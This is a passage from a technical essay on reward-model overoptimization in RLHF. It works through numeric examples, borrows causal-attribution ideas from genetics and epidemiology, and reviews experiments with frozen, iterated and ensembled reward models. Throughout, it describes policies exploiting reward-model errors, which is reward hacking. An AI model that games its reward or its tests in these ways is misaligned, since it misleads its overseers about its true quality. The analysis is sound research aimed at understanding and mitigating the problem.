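$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, not exponentially, so an absurdly high score on a rare output buys much less.

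In a hypothetical case, a reference policy gives a useless answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a garbled one 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2 respectively, but only the good answer is worth anything.

| Method | Good answers | Garbled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Best of 45 (the ideal *n*) | 95% | 4% |
| Best of 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
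| KL penalty with the ideal β (0.29) | 62% | 19% |
| χ² penalty with β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

No strength of KL penalty gets beyond 62% here, because a weak penalty lets the garbled answers take over and a strong one leaves too many useless answers.

Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method reaches the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and that its performance never falls below a guaranteed level however many outputs it draws. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as *n* grew, while that of the pessimistic method held steady. But the right β depends on the reward model's error and on the coverage, and developers don't usually know either. With a β of 0.0005, for example, the pessimistic policy in the table would give only garbled answers.

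### Selecting on noise

One could object that none of this requires a distribution shift. Suppose a reward model scores ten equally good outputs with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring output will look about 1.5 points better than it is because we picked the highest score, even if all ten outputs are of a kind that appeared thousands of times in the training data.

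The chosen output in this example is no worse than the others, so the example shows disappointment rather than overoptimization. Independent, normally distributed noise slows improvement but doesn't reverse it, as the discussion of Goodhart's law explained. But a stronger version of the objection still holds, because the amount of noise can differ between good and bad outputs.

Suppose that 10% of outputs are good, and that the reward model correctly scores each of them 1. The others are worth 0, and their scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is therefore right on average about both groups. Best-of-5 returns a good output 21% of the time, about twice the starting rate. Best-of-20 does so only 4% of the time, because at least one worthless output has usually scored above 1 by luck. Ordinary noise in the scores is enough to make quality rise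 and then fall as more outputs are sampled, even if none of the outputs are unfamiliar to the reward model.

The objection is right that overoptimization doesn't require outputs outside the range of the training data. But it does require the distribution of outputs to change, because a policy that produced the same outputs as often as before would get the same gold reward. Best-of-20 is far more likely than the reference policy to return a worthless output that scored well by chance. The *n*-fold limit applies here too, because it doesn't depend on where the errors came from.

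The two sources of error call for different data. More comparisons of the same kind will average out noise in the scores of familiar outputs. But if the policy has moved to outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, those comparisons will hardly ever include such outputs.

### Whether this is still faulty learning

Faulty learning presupposes a correct objective, and the reward model's task of predicting people's preferences meets that condition fairly well.

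The reward model is trained to predict well on average over the outputs in the comparison data, but developers need it to be accurate on the outputs that the optimizer will select. One could call this a wrong objective, and developers can partly correct it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes importance weighting, which counts an old comparison more heavily if the current policy is likelier to produce its outputs. The training then depends mostly on a few comparisons. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, 10,000 comparisons between ordinary outputs provide only about as much information as 150 comparisons between best-of-16 outputs. Weighting also doesn't help with outputs that nobody has compared.

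Under a literal reading of the 2016 test, this still isn't a wrong objective, because a perfect learner with infinite data would be right about every output the reference policy can produce, and a language model gives almost any text some chance of appearing. But a text might appear only about once in 10¹⁵ samples, so the assumption of infinite data matters much more here than it does for the robot, which would meet a pet within days of working in an office.

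The robot's designers could collect the missing data once, because the office stays the same after the robot learns about pets. In iterated RLHF, the reward model still has errors elsewhere after each retraining, and further optimization moves the policy towards them, so developers cannot collect the missing data just once. The reward model's data can be called "badly chosen" at every stage, but no data chosen before optimization begins is sure to cover the outputs that the policy will reach.

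## In what sense the three causes can be separated

Calling the three causes separate could mean that they are defined as different faults, that developers can change one without changing the others, or that the damage can be divided among them. In reward-model overoptimization, the definitions do differ, and developers can change most of the causes one at a time, but they usually can't divide the damage among them.

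### An example with three outputs

Suppose that a policy can answer a prompt in only three ways:

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | True value | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The reward model is exactly right about A and B and badly overrates C. Best-of-n returns C if any of the *n* draws is C, returns B only if every draw is B, and otherwise returns A. The average true value is therefore

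$$0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.6 \times 0.49^n + 0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n)$$

The last column below gives the average true value if the reward model scored C correctly, at 0.4.

| *n* | Proxy score | True value | True value with C scored correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.937 | 0.844 | 0.880 |
| 8 | 1.003 | 0.824 | 0.899 |
| 16 | 1.093 | 0.762 | 0.900 |
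| 64 | 1.408 | 0.537 | 0.900 |

Beyond *n* = 4, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls, which is overoptimization. At *n* = 16, overrating C lowers the true value by 0.138, from 0.900 to 0.762. At *n* = 1 it has no effect, because the scores aren't used when there is only one draw.

### Whether the definitions differ

The example doesn't specify why C scores 1.6. Perhaps nobody has evaluated C, and the reward model extrapolated badly. Perhaps people looked at C in a hurry and liked it, but would have rejected it after studying it for an hour. Or perhaps they would approve of C however long they looked, even though it isn't what the designers want.

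Suppose the developers now collect 160 more labels on outputs from the reference policy, where a label is one person's evaluation of one output. Suppose also that a single label on C is enough to set its score to whatever that person thinks of it. The expected true value of best-of-16 then depends on why the score was wrong:

| Why C scores 1.6 | After 160 quick labels | After 160 slow, careful labels |
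| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has evaluated C | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| People approve of C only when they hurry | 0.762 | 0.895 |
| People always approve of C | 0.762 | 0.762 |

(The best figure is 0.895 and not 0.900 because there is a 3.9% chance that none of the 160 outputs is C.)

Before the new labels arrive, all three situations produce the same curves, so developers can't tell them apart by measuring proxy and true reward at different values of *n*. But they need different remedies, and the 2016 definitions classify them by remedy. If people always approve of C, the harm would remain even after perfect learning from unlimited labels, so the objective is wrong. If people approve of C only when they hurry, developers need better evaluations, which are expensive, so the cause is the cost of evaluation. If nobody has evaluated C, more data of the ordinary kind would fix the problem, so the learning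 was faulty. This last situation also meets the definition of costly evaluation, because the developers would have had someone look at C if labels were free. The definitions are therefore different, but one accident can meet two of them.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, distinguishes deciding which of two mutually exclusive causes lies behind a case from analysing several causes that interact to produce one result. He blames confusing the two for the old quarrel over nature and nurture, in which people assumed a trait must come from either genes or environment. Finding out why C scores 1.6 means deciding between alternatives, and a classification is the right tool for that. But if nobody evaluated C, the missing label, the bad extrapolation and the selection all helped to produce the same bad answer, and a classification can't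 show how they combined.

### Changing one cause at a time

Developers can change *n* without changing the scores, or correct the score of C without changing *n*. With correct scores, going from one draw to 16 raises the true value from 0.743 to 0.900, so selection does no harm by itself. Gans proves a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty. If the reward equals true quality, the optimal policy's average quality is at least as high as the reference policy's, however weak the penalty. The exponential reweighting described earlier then favours outputs only for their true quality.

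Overrating C does no harm by itself either, as the row for *n* = 1 shows. None of the loss of 0.138 would therefore occur without both the scoring error and the selection. But correcting the score is the better intervention. It raises the true value from 0.762 to 0.900, while giving up selection lowers it to 0.743, because the system then returns B about half the time.

The cost of evaluation is harder to change on its own, because it affects the loss only through the labels that developers collect. Suppose that nobody has evaluated C yet and that the developers have $100 to spend on labels. At $10 each, they can buy ten, and the probability that all ten miss C is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. At $1 each, they can buy a hundred, and the probability that all of them miss C falls to 13%. The expected loss at *n* = 16 falls from 0.113 to 0.018. If we hold the reward model's scores fixed while we change the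 price, the price has no effect. To measure what cost contributes, we should therefore let the developers respond to the new price and let the scores change with the labels they collect.

### How labels and selection trade off

For *n* of about 8 or more, the expected loss after *M* labels on reference outputs is very nearly

$$0.5 \times 0.98^M \times (1 - 0.98^n)$$

The 0.5 is what a user loses by getting C instead of A. The next factor is the probability that every label missed C, and the last is the probability that C turns up among the *n* draws. Since these factors multiply, halving any of them halves the expected loss, whatever the other two are. Developers can therefore calculate how much a given change would reduce the expected loss without dividing the damage among the causes. Some limits combine differently. In the bound that Aouad and colleagues derived, for example, the gain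 depends on the smaller of two limits, so relaxing the larger one has no effect.

The developers can also choose to label the outputs that best-of-16 returns instead of ordinary ones. Best-of-16 returns C more often than the reference model produces it, which makes the error harmful but also easier to find. It returns something other than C only if all 16 draws miss C, so *M* labels on returned outputs all miss C with probability 0.98^(16*M*). Ten labels on returned outputs therefore have the same 3.9% chance of missing C as 160 labels on reference outputs.

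Labels on best-of-16 winners are efficient here only because the reward model already ranks C at the top. Output B wins about once in 90,000 tries, so these labels would be almost useless for correcting a mistake about B.

If the developers collect ten labels, correct the reward model and then release the system with the same *n*, the expected loss is as follows:

| Where the ten labels come from | *n* = 4 | *n* = 16 |
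| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference outputs | 0.029 | 0.113 |
| Best-of-*n* winners | 0.016 | 0.005 |

Even the effect of selection depends on what we hold fixed. When the labels are on reference outputs, they stay the same as *n* increases, and more selection makes the results worse. But if we hold fixed the rule of labelling whatever the system returns, increasing *n* also improves the labels, and the results get better.

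### Why interacting causes have no shares

Lewontin argues that when causes interact, we cannot say how much of an effect, such as the 0.138 here, is due to each. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each of them laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is meaningless to measure who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. He says it makes no more sense to ask what proportion of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and what proportion to water.

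Some damage from overoptimization can be divided among its causes. Suppose that C scores 1.6 on half of all prompts because nobody evaluated it, and on the other half because people approve of it. At *n* = 16, each fault does 0.138 of damage on its own half of the prompts, or 0.069 averaged over all of them. Because no prompt has both faults, fixing one removes exactly its share of the damage, and the two shares add up to the total. On any single prompt, however, the damage can't be divided between the scoring error and the selection.

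A common alternative is to ask about variation. We can't say how much of one plant's height is due to its genes, but we can ask how much of the variation in height across a field is associated with differences in genes. Analysis of variance answers such questions by splitting the variation into a part for each cause and a part for their interaction.

Suppose half of a collection of systems use one draw and half use best-of-16, and half of each group overrate C. The true value is 0.743 for all systems that use one draw. For those that use best-of-16, it is 0.762 if they overrate C and 0.900 if they don't. Analysis of variance attributes about 45% of the variation to selection, 28% to the scoring error and 28% to the interaction. If only one system in ten used best-of-16, the scoring error's share would drop to 4%, although its effect on any given system would be unchanged. Lewontin calls the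 method a local analysis because its results depend on how common each combination is in the population.

He also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If every system in the evenly divided collection switched to best-of-16, selection would no longer vary, but the variance would rise from 0.0043 to 0.0048 because the scoring error would then affect every system that has it.

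Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction", a table of the result for each combination of causes. The table of true values by *n*, with C overrated and with C scored correctly, is a small example of one. Analysis of variance can recover such a relationship only when the effects add up, so that one cause makes the same difference at every level of the other. In the example, the difference made by the scoring error grows from 0 at *n* = 1 to 0.363 at *n* = 64.

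The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance but argues that there is a better measure of causal strength. One natural measure is the change in the result when a cause moves between two stated levels and everything else stays the same. By that measure, overrating C lowers the result by 0.036 at *n* = 4 and by 0.138 at *n* = 16. Both figures are correct, and developers could use either, but neither is a share of a fixed total.

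Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly distinguish effects from the measurable factors behind them. This difference matters in real systems. A comparison of several developers might show that results vary with the choice of reward model, which is an effect, without showing whether the responsible factor was the model's size, the number of labels or the range of outputs the labels covered.

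### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask what share of a disease is due to smoking. Many of them still use the framework that Rothman set out in *Causes* (1976). He defined a cause as anything that "initiates or permits" an effect, alone or together with other causes (quoted in *types of causes*, an educational note). A set of causes that together guarantee the effect is a sufficient cause, and its members are component causes. People often draw each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices.

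Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the consequences with made-up rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If the people who both smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. Together the shares come to 142%. Of the 12 cases, one would have happened anyway, three needed only smoking, two needed only drinking, and six needed both. The calculation counts those six twice. (This breakdown assumes that neither habit prevents any cancers. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, make the same kind of assumption for smoking and asbestos.)

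The same thing happens when we count bad answers in the example. Over 1,000 prompts, best-of-16 returns C about 276 times. With correct scores it would almost never return C, so the scoring error accounts for 100% of these answers. With a single draw, C would appear about 20 times, so selection accounts for 93%, and the two shares add up to 193%.

Rothman and Greenland say there is no upper limit to such a sum, and describe a dispute in which people overlooked this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that much less than 40% was left over. The reply fails because one case of cancer can have several of these causes. It would be the same mistake to argue that, because a better reward model would have prevented an accident,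 the cost of evaluation can't have been responsible for it.

Which cause people notice also depends on what varies around them. In an example Rothman and Greenland borrow, some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will think it comes from the diet. Similarly, a developer who tries several reward models, always with best-of-16, will blame the reward model. One who tries several values of *n* with a single flawed reward model will blame selection.

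The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose people would wrongly rate C at 1.0 if anyone asked them, and the reward model, which has no label for C, scores it 1.6. Correcting only the reward model's learning lowers the score to 1.0, which still beats A. Correcting only the evaluators leaves it at 1.6, because nobody has asked them about C. At *n* = 16, either correction alone leaves the loss at 0.138, so each fault appears to account for 0% of it. Correcting both removes the loss, so together they account for all of it. In Rothman's terms, there are two pies, each containing selection and a different one of the two faults.

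*Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces these models to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who described a cause as a necessary part of a larger condition. The part cannot produce the result by itself, but the whole condition can, and something else could also have produced it. The reward model's error about C fits this description well. It is harmless without selection, but the two together cause the loss, and selection combined with the evaluators' mistake could have caused the same loss.

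### An equal split

If we insist on shares that add up to 100%, we can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. We introduce the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much loss each one adds. Each cause's share is the average loss it adds across all the orders.

The scoring error and selection can be added in two orders. In either order, the first cause adds no loss and the second adds 0.138. Averaging over the two orders attributes 0.069 to each cause, an equal split.

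The equal split follows from the Shapley value's assumption that two causes which are interchangeable in every combination get the same share. Here, neither cause has any effect alone and together they produce the whole effect, so they are interchangeable and each gets half. The split adds no information about the causes beyond what is already in the four true values.

The shares also change with choices that have nothing to do with the accident. We could split the scoring error into a missing label and a tendency to score unfamiliar outputs too highly. Both are necessary, because a reward model that gave an unlabelled C the average score of A and B would still rank A first. This gives three interchangeable causes with a share of 0.046 each, so selection's share falls from a half to a third. If we instead keep two causes but measure selection from *n* = 4 rather than *n* = 1, the scoring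 error's share rises to 0.087 and selection's falls to 0.051, because the scoring error already causes a loss of 0.036 at *n* = 4. If we divide the change in true value instead of the loss, selection's share is a gain of 0.088, while the scoring error's is still a loss of 0.069.

A more practical problem is that cases with the same shares can need different corrections. When the evaluators and the reward model both overrate C, the Shapley value (with *n* fixed at 16) again gives the two faults 0.069 each. Correcting only one fault achieves nothing in that case, but correcting the score in the original example removes the entire loss. A developer who knew only that each cause was "half responsible" couldn't tell which case applied.

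An equal split may still be reasonable for some purposes, such as dividing a bill between the team that trained the reward model and the team that chose *n*. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes an alternative called "causal pie weights", which are assigned to classes of pies instead of single causes and add up to 100%. In the original example, weights of this kind would assign the whole loss to "scoring error and selection together" and none to either alone. This is more useful than an equal split because it records that the two causes acted jointly.

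### A chain or a set of joint conditions

One can picture the causes as a chain or as a set of joint conditions. In a chain, each cause produces the next: evaluation is expensive, so developers collect few labels, so the reward model makes errors, which the optimizer exploits. Joint conditions needn't produce one another, but the accident happens only when all are present.

Assigning each cause a share of the damage can't distinguish a chain of causes from a set of joint conditions, because removing any one cause prevents all the damage in both cases. They differ in whether changing one cause changes another. When labels become cheaper, developers can collect more of them and the reward model's errors change, so the price of labels and those errors are links in a chain. When developers raise *n* and keep the same reward model, the score of C stays at 1.6, so selection and the scoring error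 are joint conditions.

An accident can combine both patterns. In an example from Rothman and Greenland, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the poor balance form a chain, but the injury did not cause the ice. Rothman and Greenland treat the injury and the ice as parts of the same sufficient cause even though they acted years apart. Overoptimization usually combines both patterns too. The cost of evaluation leads to the scoring error, and selection, like the ice, is a separate cause that contributes to the accident.

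The chain fits the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues quite well, since the labels took thousands of hours and the reward model learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries. A chain also fits the study by Wen and colleagues, but its middle link is different. Because thorough evaluation takes a lot of effort, the evaluators had less time for each judgement and approved wrong answers, and more judgements of the same kind would not have corrected this. For coding agents, the chain runs from the effort of a thorough review to a set of tests that takes less effort, and it needn't include a learned reward model.

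In other cases, the causes do not form such a chain. More judgements from the same camera angle would not have exposed the simulated robot hand's trick, so a shortage of labels did not contribute to that failure. Gao and colleagues deliberately varied the number of labels. Cost explains why anyone would run such an experiment, but in the experiment itself the number of labels, the size of the reward model and the amount of optimization were separate settings that jointly determined the gold reward.

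In iterated RLHF, the causal chain forms a loop because the current policy determines which outputs people label next. Selection therefore affects the errors that it exploits, so it is not an outside condition like the ice. The calculation with ten labels on best-of-*n* winners is one round of this loop. The expected loss was smaller with *n* = 16 than with *n* = 4, even though stronger selection would have done more damage if the reward model had stayed the same.

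## Experiments that change one cause and leave the others

In the example with three outputs, we could correct only the score of C. Real training runs are harder to control. A team that collects more comparisons usually collects them on different outputs too, and a team that retrains its reward model often trains its policy for longer. The experiments below all come close to changing only one thing, but several also change a second.

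### Frozen and updated reward models

The earliest of these experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. Their method trains the policy and the reward model at the same time, so people keep comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour. To test whether this mattered, the team also trained the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start, when the policy was still acting at random.

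In these tests a program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Both versions got 700 comparisons on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, the normal version got 5,500 and the other got 5,000. Because the program made no mistakes and the number of labels was almost the same, the main difference was in what the clips showed. The policies whose reward models had only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same shots.

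In the terms of the 2016 taxonomy, this is faulty learning caused by optimizer-induced shift. The test is harsh, though, because random play covers very little of what a competent player does. A language model's reference policy already writes passable answers, so comparisons between those answers should be more useful later in training.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a version without this weakness. A full training run used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. After successful runs on nine games, the team froze the finished reward models and trained new policies against them from scratch. Each frozen model had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons, including many clips of skilled play, before the new policy began training. If a shortage of labels were the only problem, the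 new policies should have done better than the originals.

New policies trained with the fixed reward models didn't do significantly better than the original policies in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. Thousands of error-free labels on one policy's behaviour were not enough to make the reward model accurate for a second policy trained on the same game. When labelling continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues found only temporary drops of this kind, because the evaluator could mark down an exploit once the policy began to use it often.

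Updating the reward model didn't require more labels in either study, but evaluators had to be available throughout training. In the Atari runs with human labellers, contractors had to label new clips about every six hours. A remedy for faulty learning can therefore be impractical if evaluation takes a lot of time or money.

Neither team had much success with active learning. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked for labels on the clips where the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit over random choice and dropped the method.

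### Human labels and a program's labels

Ibarz and colleagues also compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on the same number of labels from the program. The human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in Beamrider. The human labelers might have made careless mistakes or wanted something other than a high game score.

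To separate these explanations, the team made the program give wrong labels at random. The human labellers had made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. Random errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the results in Breakout and Pong. In those games the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes gained by letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the player down for dying, which the game doesn't do, and the policy became passive. If the game score is the intended objective, these are wrong objectives by the 2016 test, because unlimited labels from the same people would teach the same preferences. This separates two causes fairly cleanly, but it relies on a single run with human labels per game.

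The effect of the number of labels was harder to isolate. In the game Hero, extra comparisons made no difference to a policy trained without demonstrations, but they helped one that had first learned from an expert's demonstrations. This is probably because an unskilled policy never reaches the parts of the game where a comparison would be informative. But the demonstrations also taught the policy directly, so they changed more than which clips the evaluator compared.

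### Repeated rounds with language models

Developers of language models usually retrain the reward model in separate rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace this practice to a 2022 paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues used repeated rounds because their reward models had little data on high-scoring outputs and were unreliable there. In each round, they restarted the policy from the same supervised model.

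Wolf and colleagues studied such rounds using a gold model of 7 billion parameters instead of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The team then trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

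In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, this collapse had disappeared in every configuration that restarted the policy from the reference policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, but only slightly after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration.

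Each round produces 1,000 new comparisons, and developers have to decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf and colleagues tried three answers, which help to separate the number of comparisons from the range of outputs they cover:

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Whose outputs | Gold reward far from the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First round | 1,000 | Reference policy | Falls below zero |
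| Fourth round, latest data only | 1,000 | Latest policy | Stays positive |
| Fourth round, fixed-size sample | 1,000 | Policies from all rounds | Stays positive |
| Fourth round, all data | 4,000 | Policies from all rounds | Stays positive |

The first three rows have the same number of comparisons, so better coverage of the policy's outputs must have been enough to prevent the collapse. The last two rows use the same mixture of rounds, but the larger dataset gave a higher gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone.

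Coverage and quantity therefore both seem to matter, and coverage seems to matter most for the collapse. But the experiments don't fully separate the two. The team made five passes over whatever data they used, so four times as much data also meant four times as much training. The outputs also differed slightly, because each strategy produced different reward models and therefore different policies in the middle rounds. The most useful additional experiment would be to train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons between the reference policy's outputs. If that model also avoided the collapse, quantity alone would have been enough to prevent it.

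Wolf and colleagues also tested what they call coverage, but this was coverage of the prompts. Ensuring that each instruction appeared exactly once in the fixed-size sample made little difference.

All three strategies need the same number of new labels in each round. A team that uses the fixed-size sample saves computing time but still pays for 4,000 comparisons, so these results don't show what developers should do when they can afford fewer.

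The policy's starting point also mattered. With fixed-size sampling in both cases, policies that restarted from the reference policy improved every round. Those that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then their outputs had lost much of their variety, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reinforce, and a better reward model could not easily repair the damage done under an earlier one.

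This counts against Gao and colleagues' prediction that each round adds a further gain, since the distances would add up when training carries on from one round to the next. But Wolf and colleagues let the policy overoptimize before they retrained the reward model. Developers who stop each round earlier might still get the predicted gains.

It is also unclear whether further rounds would converge. Wolf and colleagues consider a "performatively stable" reward model, which stays the same when developers retrain it on the outputs of the policy optimized against it. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition. In the example with three outputs, A scores 0.9, so lowering C's score from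 0.91 to 0.89 would make best-of-n with a large *n* switch from C to A almost every time.

### Restraining the policy

A KL penalty leaves the labels and the reward model alone and changes only how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that it did no more for the gold reward than stopping early, and Kwa and colleagues showed that it can fail badly when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The example with three outputs shows what it can do in a more ordinary case. If we apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to the same scores, we get these average true values:

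| Penalty coefficient β | C overrated | C scored correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.777 |
| 0.2 | 0.612 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.411 | 0.886 |

The reference policy's average is 0.743. When C is overrated, no penalty raises the average above 0.758, because a penalty strong enough to suppress C also prevents the policy from learning to prefer A to B. When C's score is correct, weaker penalties give better results. The penalty limits the damage from whichever of the three causes made the score wrong, but it removes none of them and also prevents some genuine improvement.

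### Combining several reward models

Developers can also try to make the score more cautious by training an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combine. Coste and colleagues (2023) proposed ensembles with conservative optimization as a remedy for overoptimization. One conservative rule uses the lowest score that any member gives. According to Wolf and colleagues, averaging the members' scores brought only limited improvement in that work. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

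A short calculation shows why the lowest score can work better than the average. Suppose five reward models each have an independent 50% chance of scoring C at 1.6 instead of 0.4, and all correctly score A at 0.9. The lowest score puts C above A only if all five models make the mistake, which happens 3% of the time. The average puts C above A if at least three do, which happens 50% of the time, so it is no better than a single model.

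The calculation holds only if the models' errors are independent. If all five models learned from people who approve of C, they will all overrate it, and neither rule will help. Ensembles therefore address only the learning errors that differ between members, and can't correct the evaluators' mistakes.

Wolf and colleagues tested a variant of the ensemble that combined reward models from successive rounds, each trained on a different policy's outputs. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, using either the average or the lowest score did much better, and by the fourth round both nearly matched a single model trained on all the data. The same gold model supplied the labels at both sizes, so the smaller proxies' limited capacity to learn apparently held their ensembles back.

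### Removing one known bias

Developers often know of a specific fault in their reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and try to remove it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can make the policy exploit a different fault. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a fixed reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

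$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

The experiments used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and kept the prompts, reward model and training algorithm the same.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
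| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty did not change stated confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

A made-up example shows how such a substitution could work. Suppose that the reward model adds a bonus for length and a bonus for confidence to the true value of an answer:

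| Answer | True value | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Padded | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With both bonuses in place, the padded answer wins, and its true value is 1. If the developers remove only the length bonus, the padded answer's score falls to 1 and the overconfident answer wins, with a true value of 0. If they remove only the confidence bonus, the padded answer still wins. If they remove both, the careful answer wins, with a true value of 2. Removing the length bonus therefore lowers the true value of the winning answer if the confidence bonus is still present, but raises it if the confidence bonus is already gone. Two faults that both come from the reward model's learning can interact in the same way as causes with separate origins.

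It is less certain that this happened in the experiment. A length penalty can raise stated confidence directly, because phrases that express doubt use up tokens. Lamparth and colleagues mention this, and add that reward models score a lack of hedging as confidence. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact. They could test whether the policy was exploiting a bias towards confidence by repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't have that bias. If confidence rose just as much, the penalty alone would explain the rise.

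The penalty is also a new part of the objective, and the developers wrote it themselves. They wanted less padding, but the formula rewards any cut in length, including the removal of a useful fact. In the terms of the 2016 taxonomy, they tried to repair faulty learning by changing the objective and may have made it wrong in another way.

Developers can easily miss this kind of failure if they test the corrected reward model on a fixed set of outputs. In the made-up example, removing the length bonus would look like a complete success if the test set had only careful and padded answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases in which every measurement on the test outputs is identical, including the true rewards, but optimization has different results. One correction succeeds, one succeeds but makes another bias worse, one replaces the original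 bias with a harmful one, and one just lowers the true reward. Only the reference policy differs between the cases. Measuring the true reward and the other biases on the optimized policy's own outputs is enough to distinguish them.

Another experiment retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. On one set of prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five models. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within single prompts four of the five models now preferred shorter answers. For three of those four, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer answers. Win rates improved in two cases and got worse in two others, and best-of-n accuracy on school maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one model.

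Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another. Twelve did show an improvement in the optimized policy, but they didn't report what happened to its other biases. Predicted substitutions also don't always happen. When eight language models answered people describing personal conflicts, the answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter on average, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on the team's measure of flattery.

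### Adapting the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that tries to keep a reward model up to date with the policy without new labels, which are expensive. The reward model receives the text of an answer and also the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes as it processes the text. After each policy update, R2M retrains a small part of the reward model, treating the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the training loss widens the differences between scores.

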